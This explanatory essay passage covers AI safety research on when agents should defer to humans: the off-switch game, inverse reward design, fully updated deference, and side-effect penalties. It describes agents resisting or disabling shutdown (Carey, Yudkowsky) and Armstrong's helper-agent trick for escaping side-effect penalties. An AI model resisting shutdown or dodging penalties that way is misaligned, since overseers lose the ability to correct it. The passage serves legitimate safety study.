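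Suppose an action gains 10 but has a 10% chance of also doing harm of 1,000. The agent can first ask a person who knows whether the harm would happen, but asking subtracts 1. Acting at once has an expected value of 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −90. If the agent asks, it acts only in the 90% of cases without harm, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and it should ask. An agent that is certain there is no harm expects 10 from acting and 9 from asking, so it never asks.

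Asking can be better than acting even when the agent thinks harm is unlikely. If h is the probability it gives to the harm and L is the size of the loss, asking is better whenever h is above 1/(L − 10). That threshold is about one in a thousand for a loss of 1,000 and about one in a million for a loss of 1,000,000. The larger the possible loss to people, the smaller the probability of harm at which the agent stops to ask, which is what tying effort to human stakes was meant to achieve.

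*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's objective is whatever is good for that person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. If she chooses rationally, being switched off is evidence that the action would have been bad, so the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

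*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Stuart Russell's example of an assistant called Rob that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes it first, Alice accepts 60% of the time, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so proposing is worth 18. If Rob's range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. Rob still gains by asking, but if the question annoys Alice by more than half a point, he should book without asking.

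The result also depends on the person with the off switch choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. A robot that is certain what a person wants will wait for her decision only if it thinks she never makes mistakes. But designers can't just make a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick out anything worth proposing. In the researchers' simulations, uncertainty made the robot less useful, and more so when it had more actions to choose from.

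### Where the doubt should come from

Doubt is useful when it is about the right things. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent should treat the objective its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. In their example, Alice builds a robot to cross grass and dirt. Her reward doesn't cover lava because she never expected any, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it.

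Their model assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that works well in the world she was designing for. The probability that she would write a given reward, if her true one were w, is proportional to

exp(β × V),

where V is how well the robot would do in that world, as w measures it, if it pursued the reward she wrote. β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. In a world without lava, the robot behaves identically whether or not Alice minds lava, so V is the same in both cases. Her silence therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, and it should keep whatever doubt it started with.

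Being unsure whether Alice minds lava may not be enough to make the robot careful. Suppose the direct route takes 4 steps through lava and the detour takes 8. Each step lowers the reward by 1, and crossing the lava lowers it by 100 if Alice minds. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that she minds, the direct route has an expected reward of −14 and the detour −8, so it takes the detour. If it thinks the chance is 1%, the direct route has an expected reward of −5, so it drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of possible rewards from its beliefs and plan for the worst of them. With this method, the robot takes the detour if any reward in the sample penalises lava.

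The researchers tested this on small grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally, even when no sensor reading identified the lava. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had mislabelled some of the lava. Planning for the worst also keeps the robot away from good surprises, such as a pot of gold it has never seen before. The researchers expected that the robot could avoid this problem by asking the designer follow-up questions.

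### Harms the agent has ruled out

All of this fails if the agent gives the harm zero probability, because it is then comparing 10 with 9 again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, which works only if the rewards the robot considers possible include one close to the true reward. For example, if a robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what Alice wants.

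Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that an agent can lose its incentive to follow a shutdown command if its programmers misspecify the possible rewards. He argues for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works correctly.

One reply is that an agent could set aside some probability for harms it hasn't thought of, but it is hard to choose how much. If the agent always allows a 1% chance of an unspecified loss of 1,000, that probability is well above the threshold of one in a thousand, so the agent asks before every action, even renaming a temporary file. If the reserve is below the threshold, it never affects what the agent does. The reserve helps only if it is larger for unfamiliar actions than for routine ones, and setting it that way requires the agent to already have some sense of where it might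 be ignorant.

Neth adds that an agent that has considered the right possibilities may still have good reason not to ask. One reason is that it might mishear the answer. In the hotel example with a range of −10 to 90, asking gains only 0.5, so if Rob mistakes yes for no or no for yes more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better by booking without asking. An agent may also decline free information if it gives extra weight to worst cases, since any evidence might mislead it, or if it doubts that it will draw the right conclusions from what it learns. Computing those conclusions exactly is intractable in general, so an agent with limited computing power should have some such doubt. In both cases, the agent is least willing to defer when it is already nearly sure.

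### When the agent has learned enough

Another objection, usually associated with Yudkowsky, is that each answer makes the agent more certain, and it stops asking once its estimate of the harm falls below the threshold. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this defeats the purpose. An agent that is unsure what people want can let them switch it off and pursue their goals themselves, or it can stay on, learn what it can from watching them, and then pursue its own final estimate of what they want. If it expects to do better by staying on, it has a reason to resist being switched off now, even though it is still unsure.

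Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a deliberately silly illustration. An AI has learned to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but it doesn't know the colour. Its makers argue that it should let them take over because they do know. It asks them the colour, they say red, and it no longer needs them.

Russell, whose research group developed the approach, replied that the example starts with an agent that has already ruled out everything people really want. He argued that a sensibly designed agent would start by giving some probability to a very wide range of human values, and would keep asking and acting cautiously while any doubt remained. People might also object to the agent staying on to observe, for example if it uses scarce resources or blocks the train tracks, so an uncertain agent should propose that too.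 If the agent ended up slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of what was possible, they would still probably be far better off than if they had worked alone.

Yudkowsky answered that the agent can stop learning without becoming certain. It stops when it expects further evidence to be less useful than what it would give up to get it, and it can predict when that will happen. He also thinks that any method people currently know how to write down would leave the agent's final estimate far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement seems to be about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected.

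Russell's 99.9% measures the agent's error by the results people get, on the assumption that a nearly right objective leads to nearly right results. Cross and colleagues' restaurant, which counts everything its customers value but in the wrong proportions, shows how this can fail when an agent optimises hard. Still, the objection applies most strongly to very capable agents. Asking is by far the easiest way for a weak agent to find out what people want, and it couldn't do much to stop them switching it off. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted the gap in their original paper. Their result assumes that the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

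Some researchers therefore avoid relying on the agent's doubt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a proof that no single reward for an agent to maximise can meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction, across a class of situations where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It instead proposes keeping several safety objectives separate from the task and ranking them above it, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for violating one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with a non-Archimedean utility, which similarly ranks some goods above any quantity of others. But if an agent with a strict ranking compares chances of harm, it will put the tiniest reduction in risk above all useful work, so designers have to specify how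 much risk to ignore.

### Teaching language models when to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and predicts how the answer to each candidate question would change its choice. It asks the best question if the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts without asking.

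In one test, the model had to identify either an animal or a patient's illness. A correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. If each question subtracts 0.05 from the score, a question is worth asking when it raises the chance of a correct animal by at least five percentage points, or the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least half a percentage point. The model kept asking about the patient for longer than a rule that stopped at a fixed level of confidence. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when each question subtracted 0.05. When each question subtracted 0.20, it scored −0.96, and the best policy was to ask nothing and score 0.

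The method needs good probabilities, but Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. This is a problem for safety because the estimates were worse where more depended on them. The experimenters also supplied the numbers for the stakes, 1 and 10. The method therefore shows that a model will spend more effort where people have more at stake if somebody specifies how much is at stake and puts that number into the calculation. Wang and colleagues, who only stated the penalty in the prompt, found that models ignored it.

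Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar method and tested it on simulated household chores, where the user has unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. The agent satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In the question-answering test, it also asked less when the user could correct it afterwards. People would want this, because it is less important to check for mistakes that the user can easily correct.

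The method looks only one question ahead, so it would miss a case like the tornado manager's, where two pieces of information matter only together. Its reward for finishing a chore can't go below zero, so the agent has no more reason to ask about the stove than about the milk unless the designers add a penalty for a kitchen fire. Both groups tested with simulated users or fixed answers, so their results don't show how people would respond to the questions.

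Without such a method, models often don't ask even when they plainly lack information. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers removed the task description partway through an agent's run and let the agent either ask what the task was or take another action. GPT-5.6 Sol kept acting in 81.3%, 94.6% and 36.7% of its responses in three simulated environments. In some responses, models acknowledged that the task was missing and then acted anyway. These models had enough information to know that they should ask, so doubt alone was not enough to make them do so.

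### Penalties for side effects

Asking works only if someone who understands the consequences is available. A second way to make the agent account for human stakes is to penalise it for large changes to the world, without specifying which changes matter. The idea is that an action that affects many possible goals will probably affect some that people have.

Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise an action for making situations harder to reach. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from situation x to situation s, from 1 if it is there already to 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty for being in situation x instead of a comparison situation b is

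the average over all s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

Suppose a robot can stand in any of 10 places in a room with a vase that is either intact or broken, which makes 20 possible situations. If we ignore travel time, walking carries no penalty, because the robot can always walk back. Breaking the vase makes 10 of the 20 situations permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5.

Tying effort to human consequences can give an agent a reason to check. In the earlier example, an agent earns 10 points for deleting one of two folders and never looks inside, because looking loses it 0.01 points and can't gain it any. Suppose it now loses 4 points for deleting something that nobody can restore, and each folder has a 50% chance of having a backup. Deleting folder A without looking is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points on average. If the agent first checks whether A has a backup, and deletes B unseen when A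 has none, it averages 9 − 0.01 = 8.99. Looking now gains it 0.99 points instead of losing it 0.01. But the agent is checking for a backup, not for land records, and it might lose just as many points for deleting the only copy of some old logs.

Choosing the comparison is much of the difficulty. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a test world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, such an agent would take the sushi away before he could eat it. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. After earning its reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, it would put the vase back to be smashed. The stepwise version removes both incentives by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. However, it has to look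 ahead to catch delayed effects, because an action such as lighting a fuse changes very little at first.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. With a for the action and ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

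where Qᵢ is the total reward it could still get if it switched to goal i, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose that doing nothing leaves three such goals worth 10, 6 and 4, and that deleting a folder leaves them worth 10, 2 and 3. The changes add up to 5 out of 20, or 0.25. Suppose that taking control of the whole server raises them to 15, 11 and 9. Those changes add up to 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Gaining control therefore costs the agent three times as much as the deletion. Relative reachability would not penalise it, because it counts only losses. The other formula treats a gain in the agent's power as a side effect, which fits the concern that people and agents depend on the same resources.

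The three researchers tested this in five small grid worlds and found that agents behaved cautiously and still did their tasks even when the other goals were random. Later in 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. A single random goal was enough for the agent to finish its tasks while avoiding many side effects. These were small learning agents in games, but a language-model agent has no estimate of how well it could pursue a random goal, so it would first need a way to produce one.

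Both penalties use the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, and the two can differ. If an agent changes the town's passwords and keeps a copy, the loss may be almost zero under either formula, even though residents can no longer reach their own records. The weight on either penalty is also hard to set, since a low one allows serious damage and a high one makes doing nothing the best choice. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding the agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable. It leaves out tasks that would have become impossible anyway, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with whatever makes them impossible. This comes closer to what people care about if the listed tasks resemble what they will want to do, but somebody again has to specify the list.

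Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, described a way to get around such penalties. The agent could build a helper that pursues the original objective without any penalty and keeps the agent's abilities exactly where they would have been if it had done nothing. The agent would then get the full reward with almost no penalty, whatever the helper did to everyone else. An agent that examines only a few plans is unlikely to find this one, but an agent that searches widely might, and it would have a strong reason to choose it.
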